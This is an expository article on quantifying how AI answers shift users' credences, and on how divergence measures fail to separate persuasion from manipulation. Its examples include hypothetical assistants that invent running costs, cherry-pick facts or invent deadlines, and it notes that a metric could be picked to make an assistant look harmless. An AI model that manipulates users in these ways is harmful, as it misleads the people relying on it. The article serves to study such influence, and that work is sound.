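# Measuring how AI outputs change beliefs, and telling persuasion from manipulation

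## Credences, questions and the influence of an AI's answer

Epistemic influence is the change that a message causes in what a person believes and how firmly they believe it. With AI systems, the message is usually an answer. Someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, an election or a purchase, and the reply makes them more confident of some things and less confident of others. Researchers want to express this change as a number so that they can compare answers or systems. They often use a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive when they differ. The size of the change alone doesn't distinguish honest advice from a swindle, because both can change a person's beliefs by the same amount.

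### Credences and questions

A person can believe some things more strongly than others. She may be sure of her own name but only fairly confident that tomorrow's meeting will go ahead. Philosophers call these strengths of belief credences and write them as numbers from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that most Bayesians think a person's credences in a set of possibilities should sum to 1 when exactly one of the possibilities must be true. One argument for this rule comes from betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and bets accordingly. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect $100 either way, so she is certain to lose $5.

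Real people may not have credences as exact as these numbers. *Probability theory and epistemology* (Loewer, 1998) records this as a standing objection to the whole approach. It matters for measurement because people asked for a number will give one whether or not they have a settled credence. Credences are best treated as an idealisation that makes the arithmetic possible.

Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant which of three heating systems, A, B or C, will cost least over ten years. Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) identifies a question with its possible answers, which is more useful for measurement than the everyday sense of a question as a kind of sentence. On their account, a question divides all the ways the world might be into groups, one for each complete answer, so exactly one answer is true. Before reading anything,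 the homeowner has credences of 0.50 in A, 0.30 in B and 0.20 in C.

Dividing a question into possible answers rests on assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, following the logicians Belnap and Steel, defines a question's presupposition as whatever must be true for the question to have a correct answer. The heating question presupposes that one of the three systems will cost less than each of the others. An assistant might reply that a fourth system would be better than all three, or that none of the three will fit the house. That reply could be very useful to the homeowner, but three credences that sum to 1 cannot represent it. Conditional questions also fit the scheme badly. If someone asks whether C will be cheapest if gas prices double, the reply "they won't double" makes the question moot without answering it, and a simple division into answers cannot represent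 that difference.

### From prior to posterior

The homeowner's credences before the assistant's reply are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior. Bayesian epistemology describes how the homeowner should update from one to the other. In the simplest case, the new information rules out an answer. If the homeowner learns for certain that A will not be the cheapest, the credence in A drops to 0 and the other two scale up proportionally until they sum to 1, which gives B 0.60 and C 0.40. The ratio between B and C stays at 3 to 2 because the new information doesn't favor either over the other.

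Most evidence only favours one answer over another. Bayes' rule covers this more general case by multiplying each prior credence by the probability of seeing the evidence if that answer were true, then rescaling the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose a consumer group has tested the running costs of the three systems and C did well, and that this result was fairly likely if C is the cheapest and unlikely otherwise.

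| Cheapest system | Prior | Probability of the test result if so | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The same step is often easier to follow in odds. The posterior odds between two answers equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one answer than the other. For C against A, the prior odds are 0.20 to 0.50, or 0.4, and the Bayes factor is 0.45 divided by 0.06, or 7.5. The posterior odds are therefore 3, which matches the table's 0.60 for C and 0.20 for A.

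Bayes' rule specifies how to update credences on evidence but leaves the choice of prior largely open. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free of bias. Two homeowners can therefore read the same test, both update correctly, and still disagree. And because the homeowner gave every answer some credence to begin with, for any posterior there is some possible evidence that would justify it. The right test result would justify a move from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), but the credences alone aren't enough to tell whether there was a test.

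### Evidence, testimony and other causes

An AI's reply can cause that shift in several ways. It may show the user evidence, such as a tariff sheet or a calculation she can redo herself, that bears on heating costs no matter who supplies it.

It may also work as testimony, where the user believes that C is cheapest because the assistant said so. This is not irrational. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the assistant would name C when C is cheapest than when it is not. If a user puts those chances at 90% and 15%, the answer has a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of C against the other two options together. Her prior odds of 1 to 4 on C then become 3 to 2, a credence of 0.60 based only on the assistant's statement.

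The reply may also cause the belief without providing evidence for it. Flattery, repetition and an alarming tone can raise a credence, although they have no bearing on heating costs and don't indicate that the assistant is reliable.

Real conversations mix evidence with testimony. A running cost quoted in a chat is evidence about heating, but the user has only the assistant's word that the figure is right. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a study that bears on how much the source matters. Rand, Pennycook and colleagues found that a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This counts against the idea that people were deferring to AI in particular, but they may still have been deferring to a supposed expert.

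### Influence and mere change

Credences can shift during a conversation for reasons unrelated to it. The homeowner might think harder about the matter, remember a neighbour's fuel bill, or just give a slightly different number the second time someone asks. The influence of an output is the difference between the credences she has after reading it and those she would have had at that moment without it. Suppose her credence in C rose from 0.20 to 0.60, but would have risen to 0.30 if she had only thought about it. The answer then caused 0.30 of the 0.40 increase.

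Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the answer. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or another activity and compare the averages, so their results describe groups far better than individuals. In the heating example, it is simplest to assume that the homeowner would have stayed at her prior without the answer, which makes the whole change influence.

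### Four assistants, one change

Imagine the homeowner's story told four times, with a different assistant in each telling and the same credences before and after.

The complete assistant accurately compares all three systems on purchase price, installation, fuel, servicing and repairs, and explains how much the result depends on future energy prices. The fabricating assistant makes up running costs. The selective assistant gives only true facts but chooses those that favour C, mentioning its low fuel use but not its expensive servicing. The pressing assistant says nothing about costs and repeatedly warns the homeowner that she must decide on C tonight, although there is no deadline.

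Each time she ends at (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). Most people would call the complete assistant's influence legitimate and would object to the fabricating and pressing assistants. The selective assistant is harder to classify, since salespeople and barristers openly argue that way and listeners allow for it. The example also leaves open which system is cheapest. The invented figures might point to the right answer by luck, and the careful comparison might be wrong if fuel prices jump.

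Some writers use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, while others reserve it for the rational kind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes this difference and adopts the wide sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the narrow sense, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. The wide sense suits measurement better because an experimenter can record that a conversation changed someone's mind before anyone has judged how it did so. It covers rational persuasion, which works through reasons the person can assess, and manipulation, which wrongs or misleads the person by its method, though philosophers dispute exactly what makes influence manipulative.

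### The comparison with expert persuaders

The subject has become more urgent because AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion.

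In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The reported effects are differences from that group, so they exclude changes that would have happened without the persuasive conversation.

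| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and kept its messages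 about as long as the debaters' messages. Without these limits, the AI replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it gave. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. These are associations, since the experimenters varied the speed and length of the AI's replies but not their accuracy. Still, they suggest that an assistant that makes up claims could change a homeowner's beliefs about as much as one that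 gives complete information, and seem no less honest to her.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Critics also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. In the fourth experiment, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person for charity than professional canvassers did, out of a £1 bonus. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cautions that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds hardly any sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections, where one campaign's chatbots got a response from 1.7% of the voters they targeted.

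Those are good reasons to doubt that AI is swinging elections, but they are weaker in the case of the homeowner, who went to the assistant herself. Tadepalli argues that AIs can win a debate but cannot make people listen, which is not a problem when the user has asked the question. Simon thinks it is even harder to change a view that someone already holds, but the homeowner has no firm view, since her credence in her favourite answer is only 0.50.

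The AISI figures also differ in kind from the homeowner's credences. A rating of 60 for a policy stance is a degree of agreement, not necessarily 60% confidence that some statement is true. The experiments tracked one rating at a time, whereas the heating question has three answers whose credences all changed at once. This leaves open whether a divergence between (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) can quantify the answer's impact on the homeowner, and whether it can tell the four assistants apart.

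## Divergence measures of belief change

The review *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* covers ten divergences and similar measures. The table gives the most common divergences for the homeowner, whose credences in heating systems A, B and C went from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.20, 0.60).

| Measure | Value for the homeowner | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of posterior from prior | 0.395 | no limit |
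| KL divergence of prior from posterior | 0.360 | no limit |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.091 | 0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.26 | 2 |

These measures use different scales, so 0.395 and 0.40 can't be meaningfully compared. The important differences are in what goes into each measure and how it ranks different changes.

### KL divergence

Kullback and Leibler introduced their measure for telling statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. To apply it to a belief change, divide each new credence by the old one, take the logarithm, and average the results using the new credences as weights. If p stands for the new credences and q for the old, the formula is

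KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

| Cheapest system | Old credence | New credence | Log of new ÷ old | Log × new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.405 | −0.081 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.099 | 0.659 |

The last column sums to 0.395, which is the homeowner's change in nats, the unit when the logarithm is natural. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and the same change is 0.57 bits. Individual terms can be negative, but the total is never negative and is zero only if no probability changed.

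*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) explains the bits in terms of yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone plans a series of such questions to find the right answer, and the plan suits the old credences. If each possible answer is actually right as often as the new credences imply, the KL divergence is the average number of extra questions they need, compared with a plan suited to the new credences.

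This is different from a gain in certainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, the average of minus the log of each credence. The homeowner's entropy fell only from 1.030 to 0.950 nats, because she replaced a moderate preference for A with a slightly stronger one for C. If she had exchanged her credences in A and C, her entropy would not have changed, but the KL divergence would have been 0.275. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, treat the fall in entropy as a difference in uncertainty and not as the information gained.

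KL divergence also depends on its direction. Averaging with the old credences as weights, and dividing old by new, gives 0.360, which is a small difference. But suppose the homeowner rules out A and moves to (0, 0.60, 0.40). The KL divergence of posterior from prior is then 0.693, while that of prior from posterior is infinite because a credence has fallen to zero. Ruling out one of three options should not produce an infinite score, which is a good reason to prefer the first direction. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) records that researchers have used both, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated.

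### Measures with an upper limit

Total variation is the amount of credence that moved. A lost 0.30 and B lost 0.10, while C gained 0.40, so the total variation is 0.40. The formula is half the sum of the absolute changes, because the full sum counts each transfer twice.

Squared distance adds up the squares of the changes, here 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.26. Squaring gives large changes disproportionate weight, so C's credence, which moved four times as far as B's, contributes sixteen times as much to the total.

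The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the old and new credences with their average, (0.35, 0.25, 0.40). The KL divergence from this average is 0.087 for the new credences and 0.094 for the old ones, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, 0.091. Swapping the old and new credences doesn't change the result. It is always finite, because the average gives some credence to every answer that had any before or after. Corander, Remes and Koski, in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, derive upper and lower bounds on it from the square of total variation. The two measures therefore roughly track each other, though they can rank a pair of changes differently.

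### Distances between answers, and odds

None of the measures so far depend on how similar the answers are. That is fine when the answers are three heating systems, but not when they are three prices, because some prices are closer together than others. Suppose the question is what system C will cost over ten years, and the homeowner has credences of 0.60 in £10,000, 0.20 in £11,000 and 0.20 in £20,000. One assistant moves 0.30 of her credence from £10,000 to £11,000, and another moves 0.30 from £10,000 to £20,000. In both cases, total variation is 0.30 and the KL divergence is 0.25.

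The Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two assistants. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) describes it as the least effort needed to move the probability in one distribution so that it matches another, where the effort depends on how far the probability moves. In the simplest version, effort is the amount of credence times the distance it moves, which gives £300 for the first assistant and £3,000 for the second. This measure is the natural choice for prices, dates and other answers with a meaningful distance between them. It adds little when the answers have no such distance. For example, if A, B and C are all one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

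The Wasserstein distance can give too much weight to remote possibilities. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example in which a probability of 1/n sits n units away from the rest. As n grows, total variation shrinks towards zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at one. An assistant that persuades a homeowner of a one-in-a-million risk of a £1 million repair bill therefore scores the same as one that raises every cost she considers possible by £1.

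Another option for a single answer is the change in log odds. The homeowner's odds on C rose sixfold, so the change is ln 6, or 1.79. This is the natural measure for comparing a belief change with the strength of some evidence, because for a Bayesian it equals the log of the Bayes factor whatever the prior was. Evidence strong enough to take the homeowner from 0.20 to 0.60 would raise a credence of 0.01 only to about 0.06. The change in log odds is the same in both cases, but total variation is 0.40 in the first and less than 0.05 in the second. The change in log odds is therefore more useful for describing the force of a message, while total variation is more useful for describing how far it moved a particular person.

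### Zeros and small credences

The KL divergence of posterior from prior is infinite whenever a credence rises from exactly zero. Duersch and Catanach defend this by arguing that no finite amount of data can restore belief in an answer that someone has strictly ruled out. They cite Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that only logical falsehoods should have a credence of zero. An infinite value therefore means that the belief changed in a way that no evidence could have produced in an ideal Bayesian.

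When a person enters 0% on a questionnaire, the zero is more likely to be a rounded number. Someone who enters 0% and later 10% probably meant "very unlikely" the first time. An experimenter could replace the zero with a small positive number, but the KL divergence then depends heavily on the number chosen. For a rise to 0.10, it is 0.144 from a starting point of 0.01, 0.367 from 0.001, and 0.596 from 0.0001. Total variation stays between 0.09 and 0.10 for all three starting points.

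Making KL symmetric does not keep it finite. *Inequalities between the Jenson Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* points out that the Jeffreys divergence, which adds KL in both directions, still goes to infinity as one credence approaches zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence approaches a finite value below 0.693. For a rise from exactly zero to 0.10, it is 0.036.

### Successive changes

Conversations change beliefs in steps, but under some measures the steps don't add up to the whole change. Suppose the homeowner passes through (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) halfway through the chat. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.107 and 0.087, which sum to 0.194, about half the 0.395 for the whole change. The squared distances of the steps sum to 0.13, also half the 0.26 for the whole change. Total variation adds up here, at 0.20 plus 0.20, but only because no credence moved back. If a chatbot talked someone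 into a view and then out of it, the total variations of the steps would have a positive sum even though she ended where she began. Signed changes in log odds always add up, so in that case they would sum to zero.

When a chatbot is scored turn by turn, the total can therefore depend on where the turns fall. Duersch and Catanach avoid this by weighting every step by the final credences. The first step then becomes 0.308 instead of 0.107, and the two steps sum to exactly 0.395. However, evaluators must recalculate the figure for an early message every time the person learns something new.

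For some measures, including KL and squared distance, a weaker kind of additivity holds on average. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, consider a Bayesian who is about to receive two pieces of evidence. Under these measures, the expected total change in belief is the same whichever piece arrives first, and also if both arrive together. They prove that no metric has this property, which rules out total variation. A metric is a symmetric distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This additivity is an average over all the evidence that might arrive, and it assumes Bayesian updating, so it need not hold in a single conversation or when credences moved because of flattery.

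### Which change is larger?

The measures also rank belief changes differently by size. For a claim that is either true or false, a rise in credence from 0.50 to 0.70 is larger than a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 on some measures and smaller on others.

| Measure | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | **0.20** | 0.09 |
| Squared distance | **0.080** | 0.016 |
| KL of prior from posterior | **0.087** | 0.071 |
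| KL of posterior from prior | 0.082 | **0.144** |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0210 | **0.0224** |
| Change in log odds | 0.85 | **2.40** |

Three measures rank the first change higher and three the second. Reversing the direction of KL is enough to reverse the answer.

Frankel and Kamenica explain much of this disagreement by measuring what a belief change is worth to someone who has to act. Suppose a person acts only if her credence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.90 is valuable because it changes what she does, but moving from 0.51 to 0.90 is worth nothing because she would have acted anyway. When her credence crosses the threshold, the value of the change is proportional to how far past the threshold it ends up.

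People measuring influence don't know every decision a belief will affect, so it makes sense to add up the value over many possible thresholds. Weighting all thresholds equally gives squared distance, up to a constant factor. Weighting each threshold r by 1/(r(1 − r)) gives KL. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so KL gives far more weight to decisions that depend on small probabilities.

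Whether a divergence measure should treat a rise in credence from 0.01 to 0.10 as a large change depends on the case. A homeowner ought to act on even a few per cent credence that she has a gas leak, so an assistant that raises her credence by this much may change what she does that evening. The same rise in her credence that an unpopular brand of boiler is the cheapest would probably change nothing.

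### The expected gain in score

KL and squared distance also have an interpretation from forecast scoring. A scoring rule awards points to a set of credences once the truth is known. It is proper if people get their highest expected score by reporting their actual credences. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how to derive a divergence from each proper rule.

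The log score is the logarithm of the credence that a person gave to the true answer. After reading the assistant's reply, the homeowner doesn't know which system is cheapest, but she can use her new credences to work out what score to expect. She expects the new credences themselves to score

0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.60 ln 0.60 = −0.950.

She can judge her old credences in the same way. The weights are still her new credences, since those are what she now believes:

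0.20 ln 0.50 + 0.20 ln 0.30 + 0.60 ln 0.20 = −1.345.

The difference is 0.395, which is the KL divergence of posterior from prior. This equality holds in general because the expected scores are Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, and subtracting the second from the first gives Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The Brier score works the same way. It is minus the squared distance between a person's credences and the truth, where the right answer has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. The homeowner now expects a score of −0.56 from her new credences and −0.82 from her old ones. The gain of 0.26 is the squared distance between her old and new credences.

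*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes such divergences geometrically. The score a person expects from her own credences, plotted against those credences, forms a bowl-shaped curve. The tangent at her old credences gives the score she would expect from them as her beliefs change. The divergence is the vertical gap between the curve and this tangent, measured at her new credences.

Few measures correspond to a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite Leonard Savage's 1971 result that, for a question with two answers, a symmetric divergence can come from a proper scoring rule only if it depends on the squared difference between the credences. This excludes total variation and Jensen-Shannon. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) considers a wider family, the f-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratios of their probabilities,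 and identifies KL as the only member that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery also report that a score related to the Wasserstein distance is improper. For numerical answers they favour the continuous ranked probability score, which is proper and rewards near misses. Its divergence adds up squared differences between cumulative credences, and comes to £90 and £900 for the two assistants that changed the homeowner's estimate of C's cost.

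All of these are gains by the person's own estimate. The homeowner's real gain in log score depends on which system is cheapest. It is 1.099 if C is cheapest, −0.405 if B is, and −0.916 if A is, as shown in the log column of the earlier table. The KL divergence averages these three values, weighted by the credences the assistant has just given her. Weighting them by her old credences instead gives −0.360. The reverse KL divergence, 0.360, is the loss she would have expected, before the conversation, from adopting the credences she now holds.

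Under a proper scoring rule, people always expect their current credences to score at least as well as any others. Anyone who changes their mind will therefore expect to have gained, whether or not they have learned anything. If the fabricating assistant talked the homeowner into C and A is the cheapest, she still expects to have gained 0.395 when she has actually lost 0.916.

Duersch and Catanach illustrate the point with a program that recognises handwritten digits. It started with equal credence in all ten digits. After examining an image of a 0, it gave the right answer a credence of 0.952, and the KL divergence was 3.02 bits. They then changed the image's label to 3, which made the prediction look badly wrong, but the divergence was still 3.02 bits because the calculation doesn't use the label. When they weighted the log ratios by the label instead, the program's gain was 3.25 bits with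 the right label and −7.11 bits with the wrong one.

### Bayesian surprise and the case for KL

The best-known use of KL to measure belief change comes from research on attention. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi define the surprise in an observation as the KL divergence of the observer's posterior from the prior. Their unit is the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of credence in a single hypothesis. The homeowner's change is 0.57 wows.

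Surprise in this sense differs from improbability. An extremely unlikely observation changes no beliefs if it is equally unlikely under every hypothesis. For example, a screen of randomly coloured dots never repeats a pattern, but viewers soon stop learning from it. Similarly, a bizarre AI reply that leaves the reader's credences on a question unchanged has had no epistemic influence on that question.

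Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and compared 10,192 gaze shifts with the predictions of six computer models. The surprise model performed nearly 20% better than the runner-up. Viewers shifted their gaze to places more surprising than average 72% of the time, and 84% of the time when all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. This is good evidence that surprise is psychologically relevant, but the model computed it from colour, motion and other simple features and did not represent what the viewers believed.

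Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, found that a KL measure of belief change correlated with children's pupil dilation when the children had first made an explicit prediction. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, KL was much worse than simple improbability at predicting how unpredictable listeners found a series of sounds. That result is evidence against KL as a measure of felt unpredictability, but it is less informative about KL as a measure of changed belief.

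*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) objects that KL divergence, as a measure of Bayesian surprise, also registers news that merely confirms what someone expected. If the homeowner's belief in C later rose from 0.60 to 0.90, with A and B ending at 0.05 each, the divergence would be 0.226, though nothing unexpected had happened. That is a fair objection to calling the divergence surprise, but the same property seems an advantage for measuring influence, since an assistant that hardens an existing opinion has influenced the person who holds it.

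The other complaint is that experienced observers barely react. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, show that surprise falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples already seen. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls the resulting learner "stubborn" and warns that it can overlook rare but important anomalies. One alternative it describes is to compare the observer's beliefs with those of a naive learner who starts with a flat prior. But a message that hardly moves a well-informed reader has had little influence on her. A low average KL may reflect the audience's knowledge more than the weakness of the message.

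The theoretical case for KL is stronger than the psychological one. Duersch and Catanach derive its logarithmic form from four requirements, including that information gained on independent questions should add up. Itti and Baldi note that KL does not depend on how the hypotheses are parameterised, so it is the same whether a model describes costs in pounds or in the logarithm of pounds. The Wasserstein distance lacks this property. The log score also depends only on the credence in the true answer, and *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that with three or more answers it is essentially the only proper score that does.

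In *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, Painsky and Wornell (2020) prove that, for questions with two answers, KL divergence is an upper bound, up to a constant factor, on the divergence of every smooth, proper and convex loss function. A low KL divergence therefore guarantees a low value on all of those measures, which makes it a cautious choice for a developer who wants to show that an assistant has little influence on users' beliefs. It is less suitable for showing that influence is large, because a slight rise in a tiny credence can produce a high KL.

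These arguments show that KL is the right measure for anyone who accepts their assumptions. Duersch and Catanach suspect that different requirements would lead to other compelling theories, and *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) notes that other distances can replace KL in the definition of surprise.

People interpreting the results may prefer a simpler measure than KL divergence. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes an AI system that searches for scientific findings likely to change its beliefs. Its developers began with KL divergence but switched to the change in average belief, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret. They still had to divide each change by the largest possible change, because that maximum depended on the prior and other settings.

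The best argument for using a bounded measure with human users is that people report credences in round numbers, and KL divergence is most sensitive near zero, where rounding distorts it most. Symmetry is a weaker argument. The prior is the belief before the message and the posterior is the belief after it, so a measure can reasonably treat them differently.

### What "amount of influence" can mean

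If two people start with the same credences and one moves further than the other along the same path, every measure here ranks that person's change as larger, provided the values are finite. So an experimenter testing whether a longer reply moves the same kind of user further towards C can usually pick whichever measure is easiest to explain. The choice matters when people start with different credences or move towards different answers. A claim such as "the AI influenced her more than him" then needs to specify the measure.

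The choice of measure can depend on its intended use. Total variation suits a reader who wants to know how much credence moved between outcomes, and log odds suit a comparison with the strength of evidence. KL is appropriate when small probabilities matter and the reported credences are precise enough, and Wasserstein when an error of £10,000 is worse than an error of £1,000. Researchers should choose before seeing the results, because measures can rank the same changes differently, as they do for 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.01 to 0.10, and a later choice could easily produce the preferred ranking.

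Any divergence measure will give the same value for all four assistants, because the homeowner's credences before and after are the same in every case. Even with the same measure, that value can change if the question is divided into a different set of possible answers.

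## How the choice of question changes the measurement

The homeowner asked which of three heating systems would cost least. If she had asked only whether it would be C, or only whether it would be B, the same change in her beliefs would have produced a different measurement.

| Question | Old credences | New credences | KL of posterior from prior | Total variation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
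| A, B or C? | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| C or not? | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.382 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| A or not? | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| B or not? | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Someone who wanted the assistant to look harmless could truthfully report 0.026 nats.

### Merging and splitting answers

Merging answers can never raise the KL divergence, by the data-processing inequality. The divergence on the full question equals the divergence on the merged question plus the merged group's new credence times the divergence inside that group. Inside "not C", the shares of A and B went from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.50 each, a divergence of 0.032. The group's new credence is 0.40, so merging lowers the total divergence by 0.013, from 0.395 to 0.382. This reduction can't be negative, and it is zero only if the merged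 answers kept their old ratio or the group's new credence is zero.

Total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence obey the same rule, but squared distance does not. A lost 0.30 and B lost 0.10, and the squares of those losses sum to 0.10. When A and B are combined, their joint loss is 0.40, and its square is 0.16. The measure that *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) calls impact can also rise when answers are combined, because it divides the sum of the absolute changes by the number of answers. It is 0.27 for the full question and 0.40 for "C or not?".

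A yes-or-no question can miss much of how a reply changes beliefs, as an example from Warstadt and Agha's *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* shows. Participants imagined a new exchange student, Maria, from a big European city, and put the chance that she was from Madrid at 0.34. Others, who also read the reply that she was from either Madrid or Moscow, put it at 0.50. The divergence is only 0.054 nats, yet another group rated the reply's helpfulness at 0.70 out of 1. Warstadt and Agha suggest that the reply may have made people surer of their estimates. Another explanation is that it ruled out every other city. If someone gave Madrid and Moscow 0.34 each beforehand, the divergence on "Which city is she from?" would be 0.386, about seven times as large.

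A very fine question would also cover what the assistant is going to write, which the reader knows for certain once she has read the reply. For a Bayesian, the KL divergence on such a question is minus the logarithm of the probability she had given to that exact reply. If that probability was one in a million, the result is 13.8 nats, whether the reply was about boilers or was nonsense. The finest question measures how unpredictable the text was, so there is no useful figure for an output's influence on everything at once.

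### Beliefs outside the question

Suppose the assistant tells the homeowner that the consumer group that tests heating systems takes money from manufacturers. Her credences in A, B and C don't change, but her credence that the group is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The divergence is zero on the heating question and 0.382 on "Is the group reliable?".

The assistant's remark affects her credences about heating only later, when the group recommends C. Suppose a reliable group would recommend C 90% of the time if C is cheapest and 15% of the time otherwise, and an unreliable group would recommend it 30% of the time either way. The recommendation would have raised her credence in C from 0.20 to 0.52 without the remark, but raises it only to 0.36 after the remark. An evaluator who checked her heating credences straight after the chat would have found no influence.

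A combined question, with a separate answer for each system and each view of the group, would have caught the change. But it is hard to know in advance which questions to combine. In another of Warstadt and Agha's dialogues, a burglar wonders whether anyone is inside a house, and an accomplice replies that someone is home if there are two cars in the driveway. The average credence that someone was home was 0.30 without the reply and 0.44 with it, a divergence of only 0.044. The reply still scored 0.89 for helpfulness, and it was useful mainly because the burglar learned to check the driveway.

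Across all the dialogues, helpfulness correlated at 0.37 with a KL score and at 0.54 with the plain difference between old and new credences. Helpfulness isn't the same as influence, and the replies never argued for "no", so this is weak evidence for preferring one measure over another. The correlations do suggest that people get something from an answer that their credences on the original question don't show.

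### Answers the user had not considered

The assistant may also mention a fourth system, D, that the homeowner has never heard of. Philosophers call this awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish refinement, which splits an existing answer into finer ones, from expansion, which adds a new one. Adding D is an expansion, and the homeowner's old credence in it was undefined rather than zero, because she had never ruled it out. Entering a zero would make the KL divergence infinite.

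Reverse Bayesianism, a rule proposed by the economists Karni and Vierø, requires credences in the old answers to keep their ratios when a new answer is added. If D now gets 0.50, then A, B and C fall to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. An evaluator could avoid the undefined prior by comparing only the old answers' relative shares, but because the rule keeps those shares fixed, the divergence would be zero even if the assistant had just moved half of her credence to a new product.

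The rule also fails in some cases. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that the partner and best friend may be planning a surprise party. The person can now reasonably consider an affair less likely relative to the two being just friends, although they have learned no new facts about that evening.

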